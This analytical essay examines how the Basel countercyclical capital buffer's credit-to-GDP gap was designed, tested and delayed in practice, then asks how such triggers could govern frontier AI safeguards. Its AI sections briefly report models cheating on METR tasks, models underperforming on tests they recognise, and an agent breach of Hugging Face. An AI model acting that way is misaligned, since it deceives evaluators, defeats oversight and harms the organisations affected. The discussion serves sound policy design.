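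These figures count the costs of the buffer but not its benefits, as Edge and Meisenzahl acknowledge. They also expected little effect on interest rates, because the studies they cite found that a 10-point increase in the capital ratio raises rates by no more than 0.45 percentage points. The effect on the wider economy may also be small. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, cite median estimates that a one-point rise in capital requirements lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and that better capitalized banks raise output in the long run. The Committee also never meant officials to follow the guide mechanically in a recession. Edge and Meisenzahl anticipated this point, arguing that officials who believed a false signal of rising risk might well have wanted the buffer even in a downturn.

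### Whether the revisions matter

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, didn't dispute the revisions but argued that Edge and Meisenzahl had set the wrong test. The buffer exists so that banks have capital when a crisis comes, which doesn't require knowing the true trend of credit. They would judge the gap by whether its real-time value rises before crises.

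They therefore compared the real-time gap with one calculated using the two-sided filter, which includes later data that nobody had at the time. If the revisions were removing errors, the second gap should have predicted crises better. It did so only when the crisis was less than four quarters away, too late for a regulator who must give banks a year's notice. At longer horizons the real-time gap did much better.

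The American episode of 2001 to 2003 illustrates their argument. The final estimate treats credit in those years as close to normal because it includes data from the much larger boom that followed, which pulled the trend up. That boom ended in a crisis, so an authority that had dismissed the alarm as false would have ignored the early part of the build-up. The Committee's gap for the United States averaged at least 7.4 points in every year from 2001 to 2007. If regulators had introduced the buffer in 2001 and kept to the guide, banks would have entered the crisis with the guide at its maximum.

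Still, the alarm was very early. The crisis began nearly six years after the end of 2001 and a little over four years after the second quarter of 2003. Both alarms were false under the three-year rule that Drehmann and colleagues used, though the second would be correct under a five-year rule. The lending that banks cut in 2002 would have been a real loss, and the benefit would have come only after years of holding the extra capital.

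The reply can be tested more directly. If revisions have nothing to do with predicting crises, moving the real-time gap closer to the final one should not improve its predictions. *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps* (Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo, 2021) tests this with data for 26 countries from 1971 to 2018. It first confirms that the American result was typical. Between 1981 and 2007, the later estimate was on average 3.3 points below the real-time one. Between the two thresholds, a difference of that size lowers the buffer guide by a full percentage point.

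The errors also followed a pattern. In the full sample, the correlation between the real-time gap and its later revision was −0.49 on average, and it was negative in every country. The further the gap was from zero, the more the filter tended to overshoot. Alessandri and colleagues used this to build a correction in three steps:

- Calculate, for past quarters, the difference between the final and the real-time gap.
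- Use differences at least six quarters old to forecast today's difference, since the most recent ones are close to zero by construction.
- Add the forecast to today's real-time gap.

In one version, the forecast carried the old difference forward. The corrected gap was less volatile than the plain gap and needed smaller revisions. It also predicted crises better across 37 crises in 22 countries, and a buffer based on it would have required more capital when those crises began.

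The revisions do some harm, although a strict reading of Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would suggest otherwise. Some of the overshooting is noise that hurts prediction, and regulators can remove part of it. But Alessandri and colleagues calculated the correction with data for the whole period and then tested it on 1981 to 2007, so some of the improvement may depend on hindsight. The two findings can both be true, because the full two-sided estimate is a poor guide that erases the early part of a boom, while a small correction for predictable error helps.

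Later comparisons also support the gap as a useful predictor. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, judged indicators by whether their signals come early enough for policy to work, don't flip back and forth, and are easy enough for officials to understand. They compared the gap with other measures at every horizon from five years to one quarter before a crisis. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report the results for six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The gap was the best single indicator from five years to two years ahead. Closer to the crisis, the best was the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. Credit growth, GDP growth, property prices and banks' reliance on wholesale and foreign funding all did worse, and their signals were often unstable.

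The gap ranked first among the measures over the warning period that a regulator needs to give a year's notice, but its lead may have narrowed since. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found that household debt and cross-border debt were about as informative as the aggregate credit measures in more recent data. Cross-border debt is of particular interest because the gap failed in 2007 and 2008, but cross-border debt measures what a country owes abroad, so it would not have picked up German banks' purchases abroad.

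Another approach is to extend the series with forecasts, so that the latest quarter is no longer at the end. However, forecasts are least reliable when credit is behaving unusually, which is also when the regulator most needs them. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that this approach worked well in Norway but made the gap worse in South Africa, especially in strong credit booms. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025), in *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps for macroprudential policy*, found that such gaps are effective at predicting the early stages of a boom, but that forecast quality varies between countries and with credit market conditions.

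### Emerging economies and short records

Most of the evidence so far comes from rich countries. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis extended their test to 53 countries and separated the emerging economies in two ways, by the World Bank's classification and by whether credit was below 100% of GDP. Either way, the gap predicted crises better than chance but less well than in advanced economies. More than three years ahead, it was barely better than chance. They attribute this to the small number of crises, no more than ten in either group. That is a fair explanation of the uncertainty, but it also means nobody can show that the gap works as well in these countries.

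Single-country studies also have few crises to test against, usually two or fewer per country, so a method can fit them by luck. *Technical Development of Countercyclical Capital Buffer Implementation in Mongolia's Banking Sector* (Oyungerel and Erdenebileg, 2025) used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 and found the gap a strong predictor of crises, along with external and fiscal imbalances. A South African Reserve Bank briefing, *Credit gap as real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (2025), compared several ways of measuring the gap and judged the one-sided filter reliable for South Africa. But in the Basel Committee's own back-test, the South African gap averaged only 1.5 points in the year before the 1989 crisis.

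Short or broken data series can distort the gap for years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated a one-off jump of 10 points in the credit ratio, such as a change in statistical definitions can cause, and the effect on the gap took more than 20 years to disappear. Japan's credit series had a break of about that size in 1998. Real economic events can also distort the gap. During the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, devaluation and defaults made Indonesia's ratio jump by 50 points, and a simulated swing like that distorted the gap for around ten years. *Credit where credit is due*, an analysis from SEACEN, a research and training centre for Asian central banks, attributes the problem to the filter's heavy use of information from the distant past.

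The choice of credit series can affect whether the gap's warning before a crisis counts as a success or a premature alarm, as it did for the Dutch crisis of 2008. In the Committee's 2010 table, which used lending by Dutch monetary institutions, the gap averaged at least 10 points in four of the five years before the crisis and 9.98 in the other. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, who generally used a broader measure of credit where they had one, say that the Dutch gap gave a warning from 1998 to 2004 and that the crisis came four years after the warning ended. They present the Netherlands as an example of a long boom that raised the trend until the gap closed.

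### Negative gaps after a crisis

A boom raises the trend, and when credit falls back the trend falls more slowly, so the gap turns negative and can stay negative for many years. When the Basel Committee adopted the guide, its own data already included examples. After Sweden's 1991 crisis, the gap averaged −18.5 points in 1994 and −24.1 in 1995, and it was still −15.1 in 1997. Japan's gap averaged about −15 between mid-2003 and mid-2005, more than a decade after its crisis began.

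The crisis of 2007–08 followed larger booms in several countries. The Committee's British series shows how such a boom raises the trend, so that the gap turns negative when credit falls back. In the second quarter of 2009, the trend stood at 149.7% of GDP and was rising by about two points a quarter. Had credit returned to its early 2007 level of 143.6%, the gap would have been −6 even if the trend had stopped rising at once. For the guide to be above zero, credit would have had to exceed 151.7% of GDP, more than in the quarter when the crisis began. Debt did fall relative to GDP in Britain, the United States and Spain in the following years, and the gap was well below zero for most of the 2010s. An authority that set the buffer by the guide alone would have kept it at zero throughout. *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, by Döme and Sigmund, found that European authorities did not follow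 the guide.

*Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) uses international data and simulations to show that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters. In the Committee's British series the two move together, but the gap is much lower. It was close to zero in early 2004, although the ratio had risen by about 14 points in the previous four years.

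A guide of zero is reasonable just after a crisis, when banks are repairing their balance sheets and regulators want them to lend. It becomes a problem if risk builds up again while the trend is still high. Japan and Switzerland both had gaps of about −14 or −15 about five years before their crises of 2007–08. Over those five years the gap rose by 8.5 points in Japan and 15 in Switzerland, but on the annual averages the guide stayed at zero in both countries.

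## Choosing an indicator and a threshold for an AI trigger

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026), a workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the closest attempt to copy the countercyclical buffer for AI. It translates six parts of Basel III, including the buffer, into rules for the models that AI companies use inside their own businesses. The paper contains no experiments, so it describes how a Basel-style trigger might work without evidence that it would.

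### Mehta's Capability Surge Index

Mehta's counterpart of the credit-to-GDP gap is the Capability Surge Index. Its main input is the recent growth rate of a quantity he calls effective compute-at-risk, added up across the most important AI companies. For a single model it is a product of three numbers:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system so far. R, also from 0 to 1, compares the model's reach with that of the most widely deployed model. Growth over a past window responds late to sudden jumps, so the index has two faster inputs. One is any crossing of a danger threshold that a company or official declared in advance, and the other is the slope of scores on standard tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with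 tools).

When the index rises, companies would have to isolate models from networks, restrict the tools they can use, deploy more slowly and submit to more audits. When progress slows, officials would relax these controls. They would have the same guided discretion as bank regulators. Mehta would measure growth over weeks to a few quarters, but a dangerous test result could trigger tighter controls immediately.

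The index adjusts a base level of controls that depends on each model's compute-at-risk, how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, and how many hours experts have spent trying to break it. Mehta weights those hours by access, counting an hour with full access to the model's internals as 1 and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2. He calls the weights placeholders. A company that tests less must accept tighter controls, whereas under a trigger that depends only on test results, it would be less likely to set off the trigger because it would find fewer problems.

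Mehta gives three reasons for requirements that tighten and loosen over time. They would restrain companies from racing each other during a surge. Companies can time their releases around a fixed threshold more easily than around a moving one. And rules that loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only get stricter.

The relative scales for A and R are a weakness, though. A model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 40. If a rival then builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's A falls to 0.4 and its score to 20, although its capabilities haven't changed. The most autonomous model always has an A of 1, so greater autonomy at the frontier adds nothing to its score. Growth in compute-at-risk among the leading companies would therefore mostly reflect training computation, and the two faster inputs would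 have to capture what it misses. Mehta considers this rescaling appropriate for a measure of the whole sector.

He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Capability is not an amount on a balance sheet, so an auditor has no accounts to reconcile. No market continuously reprices an AI company's risk. AI cycles last weeks to quarters, which leaves officials less time for judgement, and nobody can act as lender of last resort. He also raises the objection that his ratios could provide false assurance, "importing the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank ratios work. He replies that he borrows the function of each Basel rule and would test the measurements in pilot exercises. But those exercises would stage incidents and time the response, so they could show that officials act quickly on a signal but would provide little evidence about whether the index rises before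 harm occurs.

### Why a gap can miss danger

The credit-to-GDP gap subtracts the trend because a long-run rise in borrowing can be harmless. Designers of an AI trigger have no similar reason to treat the trend as safe, because a model that can break into hardened systems is equally dangerous whether it arrives when the trend predicts or a year earlier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much this matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend in the table starts at GPT-5's score and adds 14 points a year.

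| Record-setting model | Release | Score | Trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
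| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.0 | 2.0 |

If the trend were 15 points a year, Astra's gap would be about 1. Either figure is within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 159 to 165.

Over the same months, OpenAI's assessment of the danger rose considerably. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability as a precaution, and in September it rated Astra Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly below trend and Astra slightly above, so an authority that watched only the gap would have seen nothing unusual in either release.

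A general index may be the wrong place to look for a cyber risk. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), which summarises an Epoch article, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index made only of cyber benchmarks, with an interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A gap measured on that index would have picked up Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only because the model came early. A model with the same skills arriving in November would have had no gap.

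The result also depends on the choice of trend. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by only 6 points a year. If the frontier had grown at that pace after GPT-5, it would have reached about 156 by September 2026, and Astra's gap would be more than 10 points. A trend fitted to recent data absorbs an acceleration, as the British credit trend absorbed about half of the boom before 2007.

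### When to use a level, a rate or a gap

A trigger that brings safeguards into force should use a level of capability, because the harm depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's Critical threshold is such a level, since progress elsewhere in the industry doesn't change whether a given model can carry out the attacks the threshold describes. A level can go out of date when defenders improve. If software makers fix most of the flaws a model can find, the same skill does less damage, and officials would have grounds to raise the threshold.

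A rate of progress helps with planning. It indicates how soon the next level may arrive, and so how often to test and how early to start on safeguards. As the main trigger, it would be as erratic as credit growth was for banks. At the end of August 2026 the best score on Epoch's index had risen by 0.8 points in three months, equivalent to about 3 points a year. A few days later OpenAI released Astra, and the three-month rise became 5.3 points, or 21 a year. An authority following the rate would have seen a lull in August, the month in which OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. (Mehta's version would do better here, since companies would report on internal models before release.)

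Longer windows smooth the rate but make it slower to reflect changes. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, using scores that run to late 2025. It also reports a 40% acceleration, dated to October 2024, in the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Two credible indicators thus differ by six months on the date of the clearest change of pace in recent years, and by more than a factor of two on its size.

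A rate of progress also falls to zero when capabilities plateau, however high their level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. Under Mehta's rule, the extra controls would have loosened during that year, shortly before the acceleration. This would probably have done little damage because the models of 2023 were weak. With a model at the Critical level, a year without progress would not reduce the danger unless defenders had used the time to catch up.

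The gap still has a more modest use, as a prompt to bring forward a review. Companies and governments plan for a certain pace of progress, and a large gap is a sign that the plan is wrong. The gap could do more if the trend represented how fast society adapts, because a positive gap would then mean that capability had moved ahead of defences. Nobody has shown that defences improve at the pace of the AI trend. A direct comparison of attackers' and defenders' abilities would be closer to what the Basel Committee wanted to know about borrowers, but no one publishes both on a common scale.

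### How four candidate indicators compare

The questions researchers asked about the credit-to-GDP gap also apply to possible indicators for an AI trigger. The time horizon used here comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mainly on software tasks. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for specific harmful skills, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

| Indicator | Does it lead the harm? | Is it stable in real time? | Can it be gamed? | Does it saturate? |
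|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Loosely, as it isn't tied to any one harm | To within about 3 points | Yes, by training for the tests | Each test does, so it needs new ones |
| Time horizon | Loosely, as a sign of autonomy | Poorly for the newest models | Yes, including by the model itself | Nearly has |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes, if done before anyone uses the model | Depends on test version and set-up | Yes, by weak testing | Yes, quickly |
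| Incident counts | Only if small incidents come before large ones | Rises with detection effort | Yes, by not reporting | No |

Dangerous-capability evaluations can give early warning because a company can run them during training, and they are the only candidate that measures the harmful skill itself. The other two capability measures tend to arrive late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a release and that METR may skip some releases. Outsiders may also be unable to test the model that matters most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. When Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, tested the public Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8% of the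 tasks to an older model.

Incident counts are hard to interpret even when they change sharply. Epoch's newsletter reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws, so part of the rise may reflect better defence. The count would also have risen if attackers had found the flaws first.

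**Stability.** METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is the nearest AI counterpart to the real-time revisions of the credit gap. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in June 2026 that it could not produce a robust time horizon for the model, which had cheated on some of the tasks. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The horizon is longer if cheated tasks count as successes than if they count as failures.

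The highest of METR's three values is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so at 14 points a year, four and a half doublings take about a year and seven months. A trigger set at 40 hours, a working week, would fire on two of the three values. The revisions that Edge and Meisenzahl found in the American credit gap came over the years as data accumulated, but METR's three values were all available on the same day. Waiting will not settle which is right, so whoever writes the trigger has to decide in advance how to count cheating.

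Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Metavert gives Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Aigazine reports that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours. Changes of method can also shorten a consistent series. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but an authority that wanted a long, consistent series would have lost more than half of its models.

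Epoch's index is steadier, but a model's score can still shift when other models get new results, because Epoch fits the index to all the data together. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* gives GPT-5.5 Pro's first score as 159. ProPakistani, a news site, listed the model at 160 in June 2026, and the later table has 161.7. The total revision of 2.7 points is larger than any gap in the table above, but it equals only two or three months of progress. For a trigger based on a level, an error of that size is tolerable if the designer leaves a margin for it.

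**Gaming.** Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overstates some models because developers can train for particular benchmarks. It reduces the problem by running its own tests and using scores from independent leaderboards. Mehta thinks gaming is the most important structural failure his scheme could suffer. He cites banks, which lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions in their internal models, until the Basel Committee ruled that the result could not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. He proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of each company's own figure next to the standard one, and outside audits.

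Unlike a bank's assets, an AI model can behave in ways that make it look safer than it is. Mehta cites research in which models underperformed on tests that they recognised. A test result can therefore be false even if an auditor confirms that the company ran the test properly.

Unlike the credit ratio, nearly every AI test has a ceiling. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Epoch's own index avoids this only as long as people keep writing harder tests. METR's suite is nearly saturated, since by Metavert's count only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

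A single model release can saturate a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill, they scored 42.4% and 30.3%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen some of the older flaws in training, so it built a version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, puts Astra at 39% on this version. Astra may have scored lower because the newer flaws were unfamiliar, because the tasks were harder, or both. A trigger set at 50% on ExploitBench would have fired on the original version but not on the rebuilt one.

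A model's score can depend as much on the software around it as on the test. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the same model came close to a perfect score on that benchmark with a custom adapter. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do should use the set-up that produces its best performance, because an attacker will too.

On this evidence, dangerous-capability evaluations should determine when safeguards take effect. A capability index or time horizon can help schedule the evaluations, and incident counts can show whether the evaluations missed something. This role places a heavier burden on evaluations than the Basel Committee put on any single measure, because an evaluation has to be accurate about one model on the day of the decision and be rewritten every year or two.

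### Setting a threshold without a record of crises

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, acknowledges that thresholds for advanced cyber risk are hard to set and evaluate. Developers must specify when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, judge from evidence whether a model has reached that point, and work out which safeguards are enough.

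Bank regulators could fit their thresholds to dozens of past crises. There is no comparable list of large-scale AI disasters, and a handful would not help much. The credit-to-GDP gap predicted 24 of the 36 crises in the main comparison, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 50% to 80%. If AI had caused three disasters and a trigger had predicted two of them, the success rate would be the same, but the interval would be about 9% to 99%.

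A designer also cannot estimate how often an AI trigger will raise a false alarm. Banking regulators can draw on many countries with separate credit cycles and long quiet periods, but the same few AI models are in use around the world at once. If a trigger brings safeguards into force and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one or the alarm was false.

Designers can use causal reasoning in place of the missing statistics. They start from a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, and list the steps an attacker must complete. Then they identify which steps now need rare expertise and set the threshold at the point where a model could supply that expertise. Others can dispute this reasoning step by step, but it covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

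A simple comparison of costs can then show how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that a model would cause the harm without the safeguard, L the loss, e the share of that loss that the safeguard would prevent, and K the cost of the safeguard, including delay. Acting is worthwhile when

p > K / (e × L)

If the safeguard costs $0.5 billion, the harm would cost $50 billion and the safeguard would prevent half of it, the authority should act once the probability of the harm, p, exceeds 2%. Nobody can estimate p from historical frequencies, so it remains a judgement. But the formula separates disagreements about the danger from disagreements about the cost, and shows why a cheap review should have a much lower threshold than a ban on deployment.

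Companies already use a shortcut by placing the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. OpenAI applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, and Anthropic's statement on Claude Opus 4.6 likewise depended on whether the company could rule out a capability. This rule doesn't require data from past crises, and it makes missed dangers less likely. But once models score near 100% on every test, developers can't rule out any capability, and the trigger fires for every later model regardless of its actual risk. New tests, such as OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench, delay this problem.

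Smaller events can supply some of the missing data. A designer can test whether an index predicts that models will pass a given dangerous-capability evaluation within a year, though not whether it predicts catastrophe. Each skill and each leading developer would provide a test case. The claim that passing the evaluation leads to real harm would still rest on argument.

Near misses are an indicator closer to the harm. A report on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could include the model's test scores, the safeguards in force and how long people took to notice. Mehta's scheme would collect such reports in a common format and send them to a government clearing house. This part of the scheme doesn't depend on the Capability Surge Index, and regulators could begin it before anyone agrees on a threshold.

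## Twelve months' notice: how it was set, and what happened when a shock came first

Even with a good indicator, there is a delay before the safeguard takes effect. Under the Basel Committee's rules, authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, while cuts apply immediately. Authorities may give less notice, but the British, German and Belgian increases described below all came with about a year's.

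### Why increases wait and cuts do not

Notice gives banks time to adjust their capital plans. To see how much time they need, suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £10 billion of capital, exactly what regulators require. It earns 10% a year on its capital, normally pays half of that to shareholders, and isn't growing. The table shows what it would take to meet a higher requirement using only one method at a time.

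| Method | Requirement rises by 1 point | Requirement rises by 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all profits | 1 year | about 2 years 4 months |
| Keep half of profits, as usual | about 2 years | about 4 years 7 months |
| Sell new shares | £1 billion | £2.5 billion |
| Shrink risk-weighted assets | by £9.1 billion | by £20 billion |

This bank can meet a one-point increase by skipping its dividend if it has a year to prepare, but with no notice it would have to raise £1 billion from investors immediately or start cutting its lending.

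A year is too short for the bank to build the full 2.5% out of profits. An authority that wants a large buffer has to start early and move in steps, or rely on the spare capital that many banks hold above their requirements. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, relays a similar worry in *With greater additional CCyB resilience comes lower Pillar 2A add-ons*. An external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had argued that banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% before the 2007–08 crisis, and that it would be difficult to get there from a starting point of 1%. (This is one argument for the positive neutral rate, a buffer kept above zero in normal times.)

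A cut in the buffer has to take effect immediately to keep banks lending in a slump, and banks need no protection from it. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, lowered the country's buffer in 2020 without consulting the banks because a lower requirement infringes nobody's rights, according to its *General Administrative Act regarding a decrease in the domestic countercyclical capital buffer* (2020).

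The Basel Committee advised authorities to decide on the buffer at least quarterly, which limits the wait before the notice period starts. An authority that met once a year could let most of a year pass before announcing an increase. The Committee also suggested that authorities publish regular updates on the outlook, so that banks can start planning before a formal decision. The Bank of England did something like this in December 2015, when it indicated that it would expect a rate of around 1% in a standard risk environment. It announced its first increase three months later, so British banks had about fifteen months' warning instead of twelve.

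If a country gives its own banks six months' notice, the home authorities of foreign banks that lend there should match this where practical, but they may take up to twelve months. A foreign bank could then spend six months with a lower requirement than a local bank on the same kind of loan.

### Whether banks move at the announcement or at the deadline

A bank can start building capital on the day of the announcement, wait until the deadline, or do nothing because it already has enough. If a crisis arrives halfway through the year, the policy will have added capital only at banks that started early.

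In Britain in 2016, most banks had to do little to meet the increase. The Financial Policy Committee paired it with an equal cut in the extra buffers that supervisors set bank by bank, because the two covered some of the same risks. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee statement from its policy meeting, 23 March 2016* (2016), banks with about three quarters of outstanding British lending would see no rise in their total buffers. Almost all the others already held more capital than they would need to meet the new rate and the 2019 Basel III requirements together. The Committee expected any of these banks that wanted to rebuild their margin above the requirement to do so gradually.

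When the Bank of England announced a larger increase in December 2019, Edoardo Calandro of the rating agency Moody's forecast that banks' capital ratios would stay stable for 12 to 18 months, with lower payouts to shareholders making up for weaker profits (BloombergQuint, *BOE Passes Banks on Stress Tests But Raises Capital Bar*). But the Bank planned to lower banks' minimum requirements at the same time and expected the total requirement to stay broadly flat, so his forecast is little evidence of how banks respond when the total rises.

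Regulators have assumed that banks move early. In March 2020, three months before a German increase was due, BaFin assumed that banks had already built up part of the capital. The Financial Policy Committee relied on a similar assumption in July 2016, when it argued that cancelling a future increase would give the banks affected more room to lend. A cancellation helps a bank immediately only if the bank had been preparing for the increase. Both assumptions are plausible, since investors learn of an increase on the day it is announced and a bank that misses the deadline faces limits on its dividends. But neither authority offered a measurement, which would require separating the capital that banks built for the buffer from the capital they were building anyway for the rest of Basel III.

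### Adding up the whole delay

The response time starts with the measurement lag, while statisticians collect and publish the credit and GDP figures. The decision time follows, while officials meet and agree, and the notice period comes last. BaFin's *General Administrative Act governing the rate for the domestic countercyclical capital buffer* (2019) gives the dates for Germany's first increase, which illustrates all three.

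| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2018 | End of the latest quarter for which BaFin had the standard credit-to-GDP gap |
| 31 March 2019 | End of the latest quarter for which it had a German version, with a narrower definition of credit |
| 27 May 2019 | Germany's Financial Stability Committee recommends a buffer of 0.25% |
| 28 June 2019 | BaFin issues the order |
| 1 July 2020 | Banks must meet the requirement |

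Banks had to comply eighteen months after the end of the last quarter in the standard data. Twelve of those months were the notice period. The order came only a month after the recommendation.

This decision reflected the Financial Stability Committee's worries about overvalued city property, banks' lending to weaker companies, and the effect of interest rates on banks' earnings. Both versions of the gap were still below the 2-point threshold, so the buffer guide was zero. An authority that waited for the gap to cross its threshold would have started later and faced the same delay.

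The British series from earlier, with the crisis starting in the third quarter of 2007, can show the effect of such a delay if we assume that the authority follows the buffer guide exactly. The German delay, measured from the quarter the data cover to the quarter in which the rate becomes binding, was seven quarters with the standard gap and six with the national version.

| Total delay | Latest quarter the authority could act on | Gap (points) | Rate in force in 2007 Q3 |
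|---|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | 2006 Q3 | 10.0 | 2.50% |
| 5 quarters | 2006 Q2 | 9.7 | 2.41% |
| 6 quarters | 2006 Q1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 7 quarters | 2005 Q4 | 4.9 | 0.91% |
| 8 quarters | 2005 Q3 | 4.4 | 0.75% |

The first row includes only the notice period, with data and decisions arriving instantly. With delays like Germany's, British banks would have had between about a third and a half of the full buffer when the crisis began. The fifth quarter of delay reduces the buffer by almost nothing, but the sixth reduces it by more than a percentage point, because credit jumped in the spring of 2006. The reduction from a given delay depends on how late in the boom the indicator moves.

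These figures are probably too exact, because the Basel Committee calculated the series from revised data. If the first estimates available in 2006 missed part of that year's jump, the buffer would have been smaller still.

The result also depends on when the crisis is dated. The squeeze on British lending was worst in 2008, and even with a delay of six quarters the rate would have reached 2.5% in the first quarter of that year. But this assumes the authority would have let the increases go ahead after markets had seized up, when it would have had good reason to cancel them.

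Even the first row overstates the buffer an authority would have had if it followed the guide down as well as up. The gap's brief dip in the last quarter of 2006 would have cut the pending 2.5% to 2.19% immediately. The gap passed 10 again a quarter later, but the authority would have had to give another year's notice to restore the missing 0.31 percentage points, and the crisis would have come first. One quarter of noise can therefore delay part of the buffer by a year, which is a reason to ignore small dips.

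### Increases that a shock overtook

At least five times since 2016, a shock has arrived while banks were still waiting for an increase to take effect.

| Country | Increase | Announced | Due to take effect | Authority cuts the rate to zero | Notice still to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0% to 0.5% | 29 March 2016 | 29 March 2017 | 1 July 2016 | 9 months |
| Belgium | 0% to 0.5% | June 2019 | 1 July 2020 | 10 March 2020 | under 4 months |
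| Germany | 0% to 0.25% | 28 June 2019 | 1 July 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 3 months |
| France | 0.25% to 0.5% | 2019 | April 2020 | 2 April 2020 | less than a month |
| United Kingdom | 1% to 2% | 16 December 2019 | 16 December 2020 | 9 March 2020 | 9 months |

The first British case is the most awkward for the idea of a year's notice, because officials knew when the shock might come. In March 2016 the Financial Policy Committee called the referendum on leaving the European Union, set for 23 June, the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability. In the same statement it raised the buffer from March 2017, nine months after the vote. The Committee was responding to the return of risk to a standard level after the post-crisis lull, and it wanted to move gradually.

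After Britain voted to leave the EU, sterling fell 9% against a basket of currencies by 1 July, and British banks' share prices fell 20% on average. The Committee cut the rate to zero that day, but the 0.5% rate was not yet in force, so cancelling it could not reduce the capital that banks then had to hold.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016) describes how banks got immediate relief even though the increase in the countercyclical buffer was still pending. The supervisory buffers that the Bank had planned to reduce in March 2017 were already in force, so the Committee recommended that the Prudential Regulation Authority reduce them straight away, and the Authority agreed. Three quarters of banks, with 90% of the stock of lending to the British economy, gained extra room immediately, and the rest avoided an increase over the next nine months. The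 Bank put the relief at £5.7 billion of capital. The release worked because another requirement happened to cover the same risks. Without one, an authority that withdraws a pending increase can spare banks a future requirement but cannot give them extra room immediately.

The Committee's main worry about the cut was that banks would pay the capital out to shareholders. The Prudential Regulation Authority told banks it expected them not to do this. To let banks plan, the Committee announced that it expected to keep the rate at zero until at least June 2017.

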